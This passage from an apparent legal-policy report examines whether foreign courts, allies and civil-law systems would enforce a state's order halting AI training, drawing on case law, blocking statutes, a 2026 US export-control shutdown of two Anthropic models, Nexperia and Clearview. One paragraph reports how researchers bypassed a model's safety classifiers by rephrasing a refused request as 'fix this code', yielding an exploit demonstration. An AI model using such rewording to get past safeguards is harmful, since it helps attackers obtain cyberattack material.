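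The New South Wales Court of Appeal disagreed on that point in 2004 in *Robb Evans of Robb Evans and Associates v European Bank Ltd*, although Evans lost the appeal on other grounds. According to Burston, the court looked at who would receive the money, which was the cardholders. Each had lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and the American statute gave them a practical way to get their money back.

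The English Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in *The United States Securities and Exchange Commission v Manterfield* (2009). The commission (SEC) accused Glenn Manterfield of helping to defraud more than 60 Taiwanese investors, who had invested about $34 million. It was suing him in Massachusetts and asked an English court to freeze his assets in the meantime. Manterfield objected that the SEC was also seeking penalties. The SEC promised not to enforce any penalty in England, and the court upheld the freeze because the rest of the claim would return the investors' money. Burston notes, however, that a Hong Kong court had earlier refused to help the SEC even when the money was meant for investors.

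Canadian courts have gone further. In *United States v. Ivey*, Ontario's courts enforced American judgments for the cost of cleaning up a polluted site. Walker quotes the trial judge's view that comity, the respect that courts show for other states' laws, "strongly favour[ed] enforcement" because pollution was such an obvious cross-border problem. The same could be said of a dangerous AI model, but the defendants in *Ivey* had chosen to run a waste business in the United States, and the claim closely resembled a neighbour's nuisance claim. The appeal judges contrasted it with typical public laws such as export controls and bans on trading with an enemy, which a stop order resembles more closely.

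These decisions would help A if an AI system had already hurt people and A's regulator was suing to compensate them, but they do not help A enforce a halt, because a halt compensates nobody. The SEC saved its claim by dropping the governmental part. A could not do the same because its whole claim would be governmental.

A would also face a practical problem if it asked for a temporary injunction while the court considered the case. Claimants normally have to promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be unjustified. The English court excused the SEC from this promise, but Evans made one in Australia, and the Vanuatu bank later claimed on it. According to a summary by the High Court of Australia (2010), the trial judge found that the bank would otherwise have converted the money from dollars into euros and earned more. A regulator that wrongly shut down a data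 centre could owe far more.

### When the local government brings the case

*Pasquantino v. United States* also involved a foreign law, but the defendants' own government prosecuted them. They had smuggled liquor to avoid Canadian tax of about $100 on a case that cost $56. The government charged them with wire fraud, a federal offence that covers schemes to obtain money or property by deceit through interstate or international communications. In this case, the communications were telephone calls between New York and Maryland. The smugglers argued that the court would in effect be enforcing Canadian tax law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four on 26 April 2005.

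Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Pasquantino*, complained that the majority had let prosecutors bring breaches of foreign tax law into American courts whenever they chose. *Whiskey and the Wires* (Friedman 2006) also argues that this use of the wire fraud statute is inadvisable. An allied government might see this discretion as an advantage, because it could help enforce the foreign laws it supported and ignore the others.

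C's prosecutors could do the same for A only if the developer or the cloud company had broken one of C's own laws. A fraud statute like the American one would rarely fit. The smugglers cheated Canada out of tax, which the Supreme Court counted as property, whereas a developer that secretly keeps training defies A's government but takes no money from it. C would need an offence that covered the training itself, which would mean regulating AI development under its own law.

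### Whether to abolish the rule

Many scholars would like courts to drop or narrow the rule. Andreas Lowenfeld, an American law professor, criticised what he called the "public law taboo" in lectures at The Hague in the late 1970s. *Breaking the Public Law Taboo* (Dodge 2002) argues that states could gain by enforcing one another's public laws reciprocally. For example, if A and C each fear that the other's companies will carry on during a halt, both might accept a system in which either state's order binds companies in both.

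Walker argues that the usual justifications do not fit what courts do. Judges may be poorly equipped to assess a foreign tax policy, but this cannot explain why they refuse to enforce foreign tax judgments, because enforcement is not supposed to reopen the merits. A foreign government that chooses to sue also has little reason to complain if a judge then examines its laws. The remaining justification is that a ruling might embarrass the court's own government. Canadian judges are fairly unconcerned about this, partly because they expect a dialogue with the legislature, which can respond to rulings it dislikes. When the United States passed a law in 1996 that penalised foreign companies' dealings with Cuba, Canada's Parliament barred Canadian courts from enforcing judgments under it.

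Critics also argue that a blanket ban on foreign public law is unnecessary because judges can already refuse to apply any foreign law that offends local public policy. In their view, the ban mostly blocks claims that deserve to succeed. *Iran v. Barakat* (Weller 2007) relies on a 1975 resolution in which the Institute of International Law, a body of leading scholars, found no convincing reason to exclude foreign law merely because it is public. But the resolution was mainly about private disputes in which a foreign public law matters, such as a dispute over who owns an antiquity. It expressly left open claims that a foreign authority brings under its own public law. A's request would be such a claim, so the resolution does not support it.

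Defenders of the rule reply that judges have neither the evidence nor the mandate to decide which foreign commands deserve enforcement. To apply a public policy filter to A's order, a judge in C would need some idea of how dangerous the model was. The relevant test results might belong to the developer, or A might have classified them, and the cloud company would be unable to dispute them. If the judge simply trusted A, the court would have to explain why it did not also trust a government that wanted to halt a foreign company's training run to benefit its own industry. The High Court of Australia wanted to keep judges out of such comparisons.

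The argument about mandate is at least as strong. A halt in C would take business from local companies and might put local people out of work, and none of them can vote A's government out. If C's own minister orders the halt, the minister has to defend it in C's parliament. Walker's answer, that a legislature can correct a court it disagrees with, works better for a money judgment than for a halt, because money can be paid back, but a cloud company that has been offline for months may have lost its customers for good.

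Street and Cooke proposed a compromise in which the court acts only if its own government supports the foreign claim. This addresses much of the problem of mandate, and ministers can see intelligence that a court cannot. But a government willing to support A's claim could often issue a mirror order instead. The compromise would matter most where C's ministers agreed with A but had no legal power to stop the company themselves. The High Court of Australia's preference for legislation makes particular sense in that case, because ministers could otherwise use A's lawsuit to obtain a halt that their own parliament had not authorised them to order.

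## How civil-law courts treat foreign public law

A's regulator would probably do no better in Paris or Frankfurt than in London. France, Germany and most other countries in continental Europe have civil-law systems, which rest more on written codes than on earlier judgments. Their courts usually refuse to enforce foreign public law too, but on the grounds that public law is territorial, since they did not inherit the common-law rule against enforcing it. Hemler (2021), in *Improving Cross-Border Compliance by Applying Foreign Public Law in State-As-Party Cases*, finds a "public law taboo" in both kinds of system, although civil-law countries observe it to varying degrees and under different names.

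### The territorial principle

The principle holds that a state's public law has force only within its own territory. It includes the *Lotus* limit on a state's use of compulsion abroad. An older and wider version adds that courts should disregard foreign public law altogether. This doesn't follow from that limit, because a judge can consult a foreign statute without letting foreign officials into the country. The wider version also requires a clear line between public and private law, but Noll (2022), in *Limits to the Jurisdiction of States in Private Law Matters*, reports that modern scholars almost unanimously deny that a meaningful one exists.

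German courts apply a narrower version of the rule against enforcing foreign public law. According to Weller, they have no jurisdiction over claims based on such law, such as another state's tax demand, but they will apply it when a private claim depends on it. In 2006 Egypt asked a Berlin court to stop a dealer from exporting antiquities. Egypt relied on a 1983 statute that made all archaeological objects state property. The court was willing to apply the statute, but Egypt lost because it could not show that the objects had still been in Egypt when the statute took effect.

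The same approach could help A recover hardware. Suppose A's law makes a developer's chips state property as soon as the developer defies a stop order, and somebody then ships the chips to Germany. An English court would probably ask whether A's officials had taken possession of them. A German court would ask whether ownership had passed under A's law while the chips were still in A. If it had, A could sue as their owner, provided the transfer was compatible with German public policy, including the constitutional protection of property. But Weller's examples concern expropriation and antiquities, and a judge might be less willing to accept a transfer meant as punishment.

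Territoriality can also work against the company that receives a foreign order. In the 1970s the German airline LTU disputed bills from Eurocontrol, the Brussels-based European air traffic control organisation. According to an opinion for the European Court of Justice, reproduced on lagen.nu, LTU challenged the bills in a German administrative court, which dismissed the case because German courts had no jurisdiction. A cloud company in C that thinks A's stop order is unlawful may likewise find that only A's courts can annul it.

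### The resolutions of 1975 and 1977

The Institute of International Law rejected the wider version of the principle in its Wiesbaden resolution of August 1975, on which Weller relies. Under the authoritative French text, *L'application du droit public étranger* (Institut de Droit international, 1975), if a court's choice-of-law rules (which decide whose law governs a dispute) point to a foreign law, the court should also apply the public parts of that law unless they offend local public policy. The Institute took the same view of provisions that mainly serve the interests of the state, which would include a stop order.

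The resolution also explains why courts apply foreign public law less often than foreign private law. Many public laws cover only the territory of the state that made them. Courts often believe that they lack the power to make administrative decisions, or that they need not assist another state without a treaty, reciprocity or shared economic or political interests. Two allies that fear the same model would share such interests, and the preamble mentions the special solidarity between states with close ties of friendship or alliance. But the Institute was describing how courts behave and did not say that an alliance obliges them to help.

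In Oslo on 1 September 1977, the Institute of International Law returned to a question it had left open, claims by foreign authorities. Under its *Public Law Claims Instituted by a Foreign Authority* (1977), courts should in principle reject a foreign authority's claim if the claim's subject matter relates to the exercise of governmental power. The court's own state decides whether it does, so A could not decide how its claim is classified. An exception covers claims justified by their subject matter, "the needs of international cooperation or the interests of the States concerned". A court applying the exception must consider the defendant's right to fair treatment in its dealings with the authority.

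This exception is wide enough to cover a stop order that both governments want. It resembles Chief Justice Street's position in *Spycatcher*, except that a judge could apply it without a minister's support. The defendant's right to fair treatment could still be an obstacle, because A may be unwilling to show the cloud company the evidence that the model is dangerous. A's main difficulty is that the resolution binds no court, so a judge in C could follow the general rule instead.

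Hemler wants courts to go further. He argues that a court applying foreign law always acts on its own state's authority, and that the foreign state's command has no force there. Lloyd-Jones's main objection to collecting foreign taxes was that it would extend the foreign state's power into the court's territory. On Hemler's view, applying a foreign tax statute would not do that. He still expects courts to apply foreign public law only rarely. His argument would not be enough for A, because the court would still need a rule in C's own law that requires it to apply A's halt to a company in C, and the usual choice-of-law rules for contracts and injuries don't.

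### The Swiss statute

Switzerland wrote the idea behind the Wiesbaden resolution into its *Federal Act on Private International Law (PILA)* (1987). Article 13 provides that a reference to a foreign law includes all the provisions that apply to the case under that law. A provision is not excluded just because it is public law. If A's law governs a cloud contract, a Swiss judge therefore has to consider A's stop order along with A's contract law.

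Article 19 of the act covers a harder case, in which one country's law governs the contract and another country has issued the order. The judge may take a mandatory provision of that other country's law into consideration if the situation is closely connected with that law and if interests that are legitimate and "clearly preponderant" by Swiss standards require it. The judge must also consider the provision's purpose and the consequences of applying it.

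Suppose a Swiss cloud company stops serving a developer based in A because of A's stop order, and the developer sues under a contract governed by Swiss law. Article 19 lets the judge weigh A's safety concerns even though the machines are in Switzerland. An English court following *Ralli Bros* could not weigh them, which is why Bankers Trust had to pay the Libyan bank. A Swiss judge could have considered American interests before deciding whether to order payment.

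Both articles govern what law a judge considers in a dispute that is already properly before a Swiss court. The cloud company can use them to defend its decision to stop. They do not give A's regulator a claim of its own, so A cannot use them to force the company to stop.

### The European test of civil and commercial matters

A judgment from one European Union member state is enforceable in the others under the Brussels I bis Regulation, and the losing party can object only on narrow grounds. A stop order that came within the regulation would therefore be an effective way to halt work in another member state, but the regulation covers only "civil and commercial matters". Article 1, which the Court of Justice quotes in *Affaire C-494/23 Mahá* (2024), excludes tax, customs and administrative matters, as well as a state's liability for acts in the exercise of its authority.

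The Court of Justice set out the basic test in LTU v Eurocontrol in 1976. Eurocontrol had won a judgment in Belgium for unpaid charges and wanted to enforce it in Germany. The court held that "civil and commercial" has a single European meaning, whatever Belgian or German law calls the claim, and that it excludes disputes in which a public authority exercises its public powers. Eurocontrol had exercised such powers, because airlines had to use its services and it set the charges unilaterally.

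Two later cases show how the test applies when an authority seeks to stop a business practice. Conflict of Laws' *Opinion of AG Szpunar on “civil and commercial matters”* describes *Movic*, in which Belgian authorities sued Dutch companies that were reselling tickets for events in Belgium, mainly to Belgian customers. The authorities asked a Belgian court to find that the companies were using unfair commercial practices, order them to stop, and set a penalty payment in case they disobeyed. Weller (2020), in *ECJ on „civil and commercial matters“ under Article 1 (1) Brussels Ibis*, explains that the Court of Justice treated this as a civil matter because a consumer association could have sought the same order. It made no difference that the authorities had used their public powers to gather evidence.

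In one of their requests, the Belgian authorities asked that an official's sworn report alone be enough to establish future breaches. The court held that this request fell outside civil and commercial matters because private claimants have no such power.

The second case, *Eurelec*, ended differently. France's economy minister had sued two Belgian companies, Eurelec Trading and Scabel, and several French ones over allegedly anti-competitive practices, seeking a declaration, an injunction and a fine. In December 2022 the Court of Justice held that the whole action fell outside the regulation. EAPIL's *CJEU Rules Search Powers Exclude the Application of the Brussels I bis* (2023) gives two reasons. French officials had gathered evidence by searching premises and seizing documents, and obstructing them would have been a crime. Also, only the minister could ask for the fine. The court did not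 regard the requests for a declaration and an injunction as exercises of public power in themselves.

The decision is hard to reconcile with *Movic* on evidence. EAPIL also points out that private parties in many countries can get a judge's permission to search an opponent's premises, for example in intellectual property disputes. EAPIL would have excluded only the fine from the regulation. On that view, a regulator could seek an injunction and a fine in the same lawsuit and still have the injunction enforced abroad.

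The French law firm Vogel & Vogel reads *Eurelec* as a technical ruling about the minister's special powers. It disagrees with some French newspapers, which took the ruling to mean that France could no longer act against buying companies based in other member states. A case outside the regulation can still go ahead in the authority's own courts if national law allows it, but the authority loses the right to have the resulting judgment enforced in other member states.

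### Where a stop order falls

An ordinary stop order is a public-law matter, like the French claim in *Eurelec*, and is even further from private law. The French minister had to ask a court for an injunction, whereas a regulator that issues a stop order decides for itself that the company must stop. In *Movic*, the Court of Justice expressly contrasted the Belgian system with one in which the authority itself determines the consequences of a breach. If the regulator then asks a court in its own country to fine the company for disobeying the order, that fine is also a public penalty.

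An EU state could make its law more like the Belgian one. The statute would set out when training is unlawful and let both the regulator and affected private parties ask a court for an injunction. The regulator would not rely on compulsory searches or ask for a fine. If the court had jurisdiction over the foreign company, perhaps because the model threatened harm in that state, other member states might have to enforce the injunction.

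This would probably work better for a product than for a training run. The Belgian case concerned traders' dealings with consumers, which private law governs, and a case about a misleading or dangerous chatbot might be similar. A company training a model in a closed data centre has no dealings with the people it may endanger. The regulator would have to persuade the court that those people have private rights against the developer, even though the harm may never happen. It would also have to win a lawsuit before it had a judgment to enforce, which would be much slower than issuing an administrative order.

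Outside the EU, the closest equivalent is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which took effect between the EU and Ukraine in September 2023 and for the United Kingdom in July 2025. It too covers civil or commercial matters and excludes "revenue, customs or administrative matters". A judgment is not excluded merely because a government was involved, so a state that wins an ordinary contract case can use the convention. But the judgment must come from a court, so an agency's own order does not qualify. Temporary protective orders do not qualify either, even if a court grants them.

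The convention removes the fixed-sum obstacle in England, because it also covers final judgments that order someone to do or stop doing something. A private claimant from a contracting state may therefore be able to enforce an injunction in England if the convention's other conditions are met. This does not help A's regulator, because its injunction would still concern an administrative matter.

### Orders that affect private contracts

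A stop order can have more effect when a company cites it in a contract dispute. In the EU, the Rome I Regulation determines which law governs a contract. Article 9(3) also lets a court give effect to "overriding mandatory provisions" of the country where the contract has to be performed, if they make performance unlawful. These are rules that the country considers crucial for protecting its public interests and applies whatever law governs the contract. A stop order issued to prevent a catastrophe would very likely qualify. When deciding whether to give effect to such rules, the court has to consider their nature and purpose and the consequences of applying them or not.

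Article 9(3) of Rome I is deliberately close to the rule in *Ralli Bros*. An earlier European convention had a broader provision, more like the Swiss Article 19, but Britain and Germany, among others, opted out of it. The drafters of Rome I settled on the place of performance as a compromise. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, so English courts also apply Article 9(3).

The Court of Justice explained the limits of this provision in *Nikiforidis* in 2016. Grigorios Nikiforidis taught at a Greek state primary school in Nuremberg. During its debt crisis, Greece passed laws cutting public employees' pay, which reduced his by about €20,000 over just over two years. He sued in Germany, where he worked and whose law governed his contract. The Court of Justice held that a German court could not apply the Greek laws as legal rules, because the contract was not performed in Greece and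 the court was not Greek. Greece's EU membership did not change this. The German court could, however, take the Greek laws into account as facts if German contract law allowed it. The Federal Labour Court ruled in his favour in 2017.

For stop orders, the location of the machines therefore matters in much of Europe, as it does in England. If a German customer has paid for computing in A, a German court may excuse the supplier when A forbids the work. If the machines are in C, the court may at most consider A's order as a fact, without applying it as law. The supplier could then argue that the threat of heavy penalties in A made it unreasonable to expect performance. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the law governing the contract.

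A foreign prohibition can also affect what a court considers moral. In 1972 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard an insurance claim for African bronzes that had gone missing on the way from Nigeria to Hamburg. Nigeria had banned their export without a permit. The court held that the shipment offended good morals and refused to protect the owner's interest in it, without applying the ban itself. It cited the 1970 UNESCO convention on cultural property, which Germany had not yet ratified, as evidence of international opinion. As under *Regazzoni*, a contract to smuggle a model's weights out of A might fail, especially if several countries had already condemned such transfers.

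### The Fruehauf trailers

The French and Dutch courts that obstructed American orders in the Fruehauf and Sensor disputes reasoned differently. In late 1964, Fruehauf's French subsidiary agreed to sell 60 trailers, worth about 1.8 million francs, to the French truck maker Berliet, which planned to send them to China. In January 1965, the US Treasury ordered the American parent to have the contract suspended. The subsidiary asked Berliet to cancel, but Berliet refused and could have claimed more than 5 million francs in damages.

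Three French directors then went to a commercial court near Paris. In February it appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and carry out the contract, and the American side appealed. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment on 22 May 1965, in *Fruehauf v Massardy*. It reasoned that a judge in this situation must put the company's interests before the personal interests of some shareholders, even if they hold a majority. Breaking the contract could have ruined the business and left its workers without jobs.

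The subsidiary delivered the trailers under the administrator. The Treasury did not pursue the American parent, which had lost control of the French company and could no longer obey the American order. The French judges had defeated the order by treating the matter as a question of French company law, so they did not need to decide whether the order was lawful.

A could meet the same problem in B. If A orders the parent to shut down the subsidiary's data centre, local directors might ask a court in B to put an administrator in charge. Their argument would be weaker if B's government shared A's fears or if B's own law required directors to consider public safety. But a court that looked mainly at the company's finances could easily decide that the data centre should keep running.

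### The Sensor geophones

The American parent owned all of Sensor Nederland, so no local minority shareholders could object, and a customer brought the challenge. In 1982 Sensor agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles (CEP), for use in the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help companies find oil and gas. In June, after the agreement, Reagan banned such sales by American-owned foreign companies. Sensor told CEP that it had to respect the ban, and CEP sued in The Hague.

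The court decided the case in summary proceedings on 17 September. Dutch law governed the contract, but the judge accepted that a Dutch court might sometimes have to give effect to another country's mandatory rules. He therefore asked whether international law allowed the United States to regulate this sale. He found that American nationality could not justify the ban, because Sensor was a Dutch company and a 1956 treaty between the two countries treated it as one. American security could not justify the ban either, because the ban served foreign policy. He also found that selling goods of non-American origin to the Soviet Union had no direct and illegal effects within the United States.

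He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones by 18 October 1982, with a financial penalty if it did not. Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, after strong protests from European governments.

A stop order might do better under the Dutch court's test. If A had good evidence that a model being trained in B could be used to attack A's power grid, A could point to its own security and to effects within its territory. The geophones posed no comparable threat to the United States. But even if the test had been met, that would only have given Sensor a defence against CEP's claim, without entitling the US government to a Dutch court order against Sensor.

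### Laws that forbid compliance

European legislators have since made it harder for some companies to comply with foreign orders voluntarily. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996, after the United States tightened its embargo on Cuba. *Deconstructing blocking statutes* (Hemler 2025) explains that the statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars courts from recognising decisions based on those laws, and lets companies recover losses the laws cause. The annex currently lists only American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

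A Hamburg court applied this law to Telekom Deutschland in 2022. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom had cancelled its telephone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, because Telekom's parent group had a large American business. The court held that the cancellation was void and that Telekom had to keep supplying the bank. The law allows exceptions for serious economic harm, but the court thought Telekom had not plausibly shown that contracts worth only about €2,000 a month would cause any.

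The EU's blocking statute would not cover an AI stop order unless the EU added the underlying law to the annex, and it would have little reason to do so if it agreed with the halt. China's 2021 rules are more flexible because they contain no list of foreign laws, and officials can prohibit compliance with a particular measure. Soon after A announced a halt, Chinese officials could therefore forbid the Chinese subsidiary of a company in A to obey it.

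### How far the two systems differ

Civil-law courts give more effect to foreign public law than common-law courts do, mainly in private disputes. Swiss judges can consider a stop order from a country even if the contract is not performed there and is not governed by its law. German courts may treat A as the owner of chips it never physically seized. Judges can also cite the Oslo resolution as a respected argument for making an exception for an ally, though the English Court of Appeal considered something similar in the case about Iran's antiquities.

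The extra flexibility does not always help the state that issued the order. In *Fruehauf*, a civil-law court replaced a company's management to stop the company from following a foreign government's instruction.

If A's regulator asks a court to make an unwilling company stop, judges in both systems will normally refuse. Specific EU legislation does require member states to act on some of one another's public decisions. Without such legislation or a treaty, a cloud company in Zurich can keep running the model until the Swiss authorities order it to stop.

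## What a stop order achieves abroad without a foreign court

A stop order can take effect abroad within hours if the only company that has to obey it is in the country that issued it. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, ended access to two AI models in every country where people used them, without the involvement of any foreign court or government.

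### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use, with strong safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

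Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", according to CEPA, a think tank. In one case it also wrote a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to press reports summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

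The government first tried persuasion. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The officials mentioned a national security threat but gave no details, according to the source. David Sacks, a White House adviser, later said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Amodei had argued that the bypass was narrow.

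The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic still disagreed with the government but now had a legal order to obey.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access to it. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American citizens or lawful permanent residents. The requirement applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic also needed a licence to give access to a French engineer in Chicago. The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had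 not ordered a complete shutdown.

A similar order might have a narrower effect next time. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. The June order was much narrower than a halt to AI development. It did not forbid training, and Anthropic's American employees could keep working with the models.

### A doubtful legal basis

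Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters suit an emergency because they take effect without public consultation.

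Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner in the world, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

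It was also unclear whether Anthropic had been exporting anything, since its users never received the weights. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department could already control it.

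The government needed a different theory for foreigners inside the United States. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a user's question releases the model. The government might reply that competitors can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training their own model on the answers. But the same rules do not count handing over a finished program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

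Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any particular kind of answer.

### Restoration and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and worked with the government on the bypass instead of suing. Its tests showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although it also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

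The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls until 30 June, when a second letter ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes that letter and reports 18 days of restrictions. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

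Meanwhile, one customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with developers in Canada, had sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that a model's output may count as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions. It dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

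No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, which may not matter much to a government in a hurry. The order worked because Anthropic would have risked prosecution by ignoring it, and because a court would have needed more than 18 days to reach a final decision.

### Why no ally had to act

Anthropic controlled access to the models and its foreign customers had no copies, so it could withdraw the models without help from anyone abroad. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, are American companies too. A British or French mirror order would have banned the use of models that were no longer available there.

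An allied court also could have done little to obstruct the order, beyond hearing a customer's claim for breach of contract and perhaps awarding damages. In the Fruehauf case, French judges could put an administrator in charge of a factory because it was in France, but in this case there was no French factory.

Allied governments complained about the order, though mostly not about its aim. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Commission accepted that serious AI risks justified some measures but said they should not discriminate against trusted partners. President Macron of France thought it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). British hospitals had been using Fable 5, according to the MP Al Carns. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before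 the launch, but this did not protect British users from the order.

Leaders at the G7 summit in Evian that week discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to Stargardter (2026) in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Others wanted to depend less on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the episode but said it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). *Dependence Day?* (2026), which the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, called for more European digital autonomy.

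American officials probably understand the concern, because a week before the order President Trump had signed a memorandum requiring that no company be able to disable AI systems that US national security staff depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Washington then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in much the same way.

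These reactions could weaken future American stop orders. If Canada and France build their own models or buy from other suppliers, an order to a company in San Francisco will affect fewer of their users, and the United States will need the two governments' help more often. An order that exempted allies or applied equally to Americans might have caused less resentment.

### Rivals and published weights

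The June order did not affect models from other countries. CEPA notes that Chinese systems are beyond American export controls, that many have fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and that they will probably match its abilities within months. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could already do most of what Fable 5 did. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests.

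A customer who lost Fable 5 could therefore switch to a Chinese model. This matters less if a government fears something only one company's model can do, as American officials said they did. In the four-state example, customers could likewise switch to the rival in D. Stopping the parent company in A may even help that rival by giving it time and customers.

Such a letter also could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already public. American export law may not cover such a model, since the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption even for Fable 5, whose weights it had never released.

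### When a subsidiary stops obeying

A government that gives orders to a head office relies on that office's control over its foreign units. The Dutch government learned how fragile this control can be in 2025, in a dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Factories in Europe produce the wafers, the thin silicon discs that contain the chips, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cuts up and packages most of them.

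On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law on the availability of goods because he feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe. For up to a year, the company needed his approval to move assets or make certain other major decisions. In early October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech, and put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

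China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Later that month the Chinese unit told its staff they could refuse instructions from outside unless local management agreed. The Dutch head office still owned the unit but could not make the managers in Dongguan follow its instructions. It did control the supply of European wafers, and it stopped supplying them in late October, saying the unit had not paid for them.

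Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow some exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th. The company remained split, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run and kept Zhang suspended.

Karremans wanted to keep a business going, so the case is not a close match for an AI halt. But the subsidiary in B could similarly break away from its parent, especially if B's government encouraged it. The parent might have less leverage than Nexperia did, because a data centre that already has its chips and a copy of the weights needs little from head office except perhaps money, while a packaging plant needs a constant supply of wafers. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the weights on machines at home, or by making the foreign machines depend on a digital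 key that only the parent holds.

### Clearview AI and uncollected fines

Some companies have no presence in the state that wants to stop them. Clearview AI, based in New York, has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police forces and other agencies. Several European regulators found that this broke data-protection law. They fined the company and ordered it to stop collecting pictures of people in their countries, and most also ordered it to delete those it already had.

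| Regulator | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | about £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for failing to show compliance |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued |

The French regulator had given Clearview two months to comply and threatened a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. Clearview sent it no proof that it had complied. After the Dutch fine, Clearview's chief lawyer called the decision unlawful and unenforceable, and said the company had no place of business or customers in the Netherlands or elsewhere in the EU. The Austrian campaign group noyb said in October 2025 that EU authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. It filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and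 its managers, who could then face arrest if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch regulator had already said it was considering whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

In Britain, Clearview did appeal, arguing that the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, had no power over it. A tribunal agreed in October 2023. By then all of Clearview's customers were police or security agencies outside the UK and the EU, or their contractors. The tribunal thought that data-protection law did not cover the activities of foreign governments, and so did not cover Clearview's work for them.

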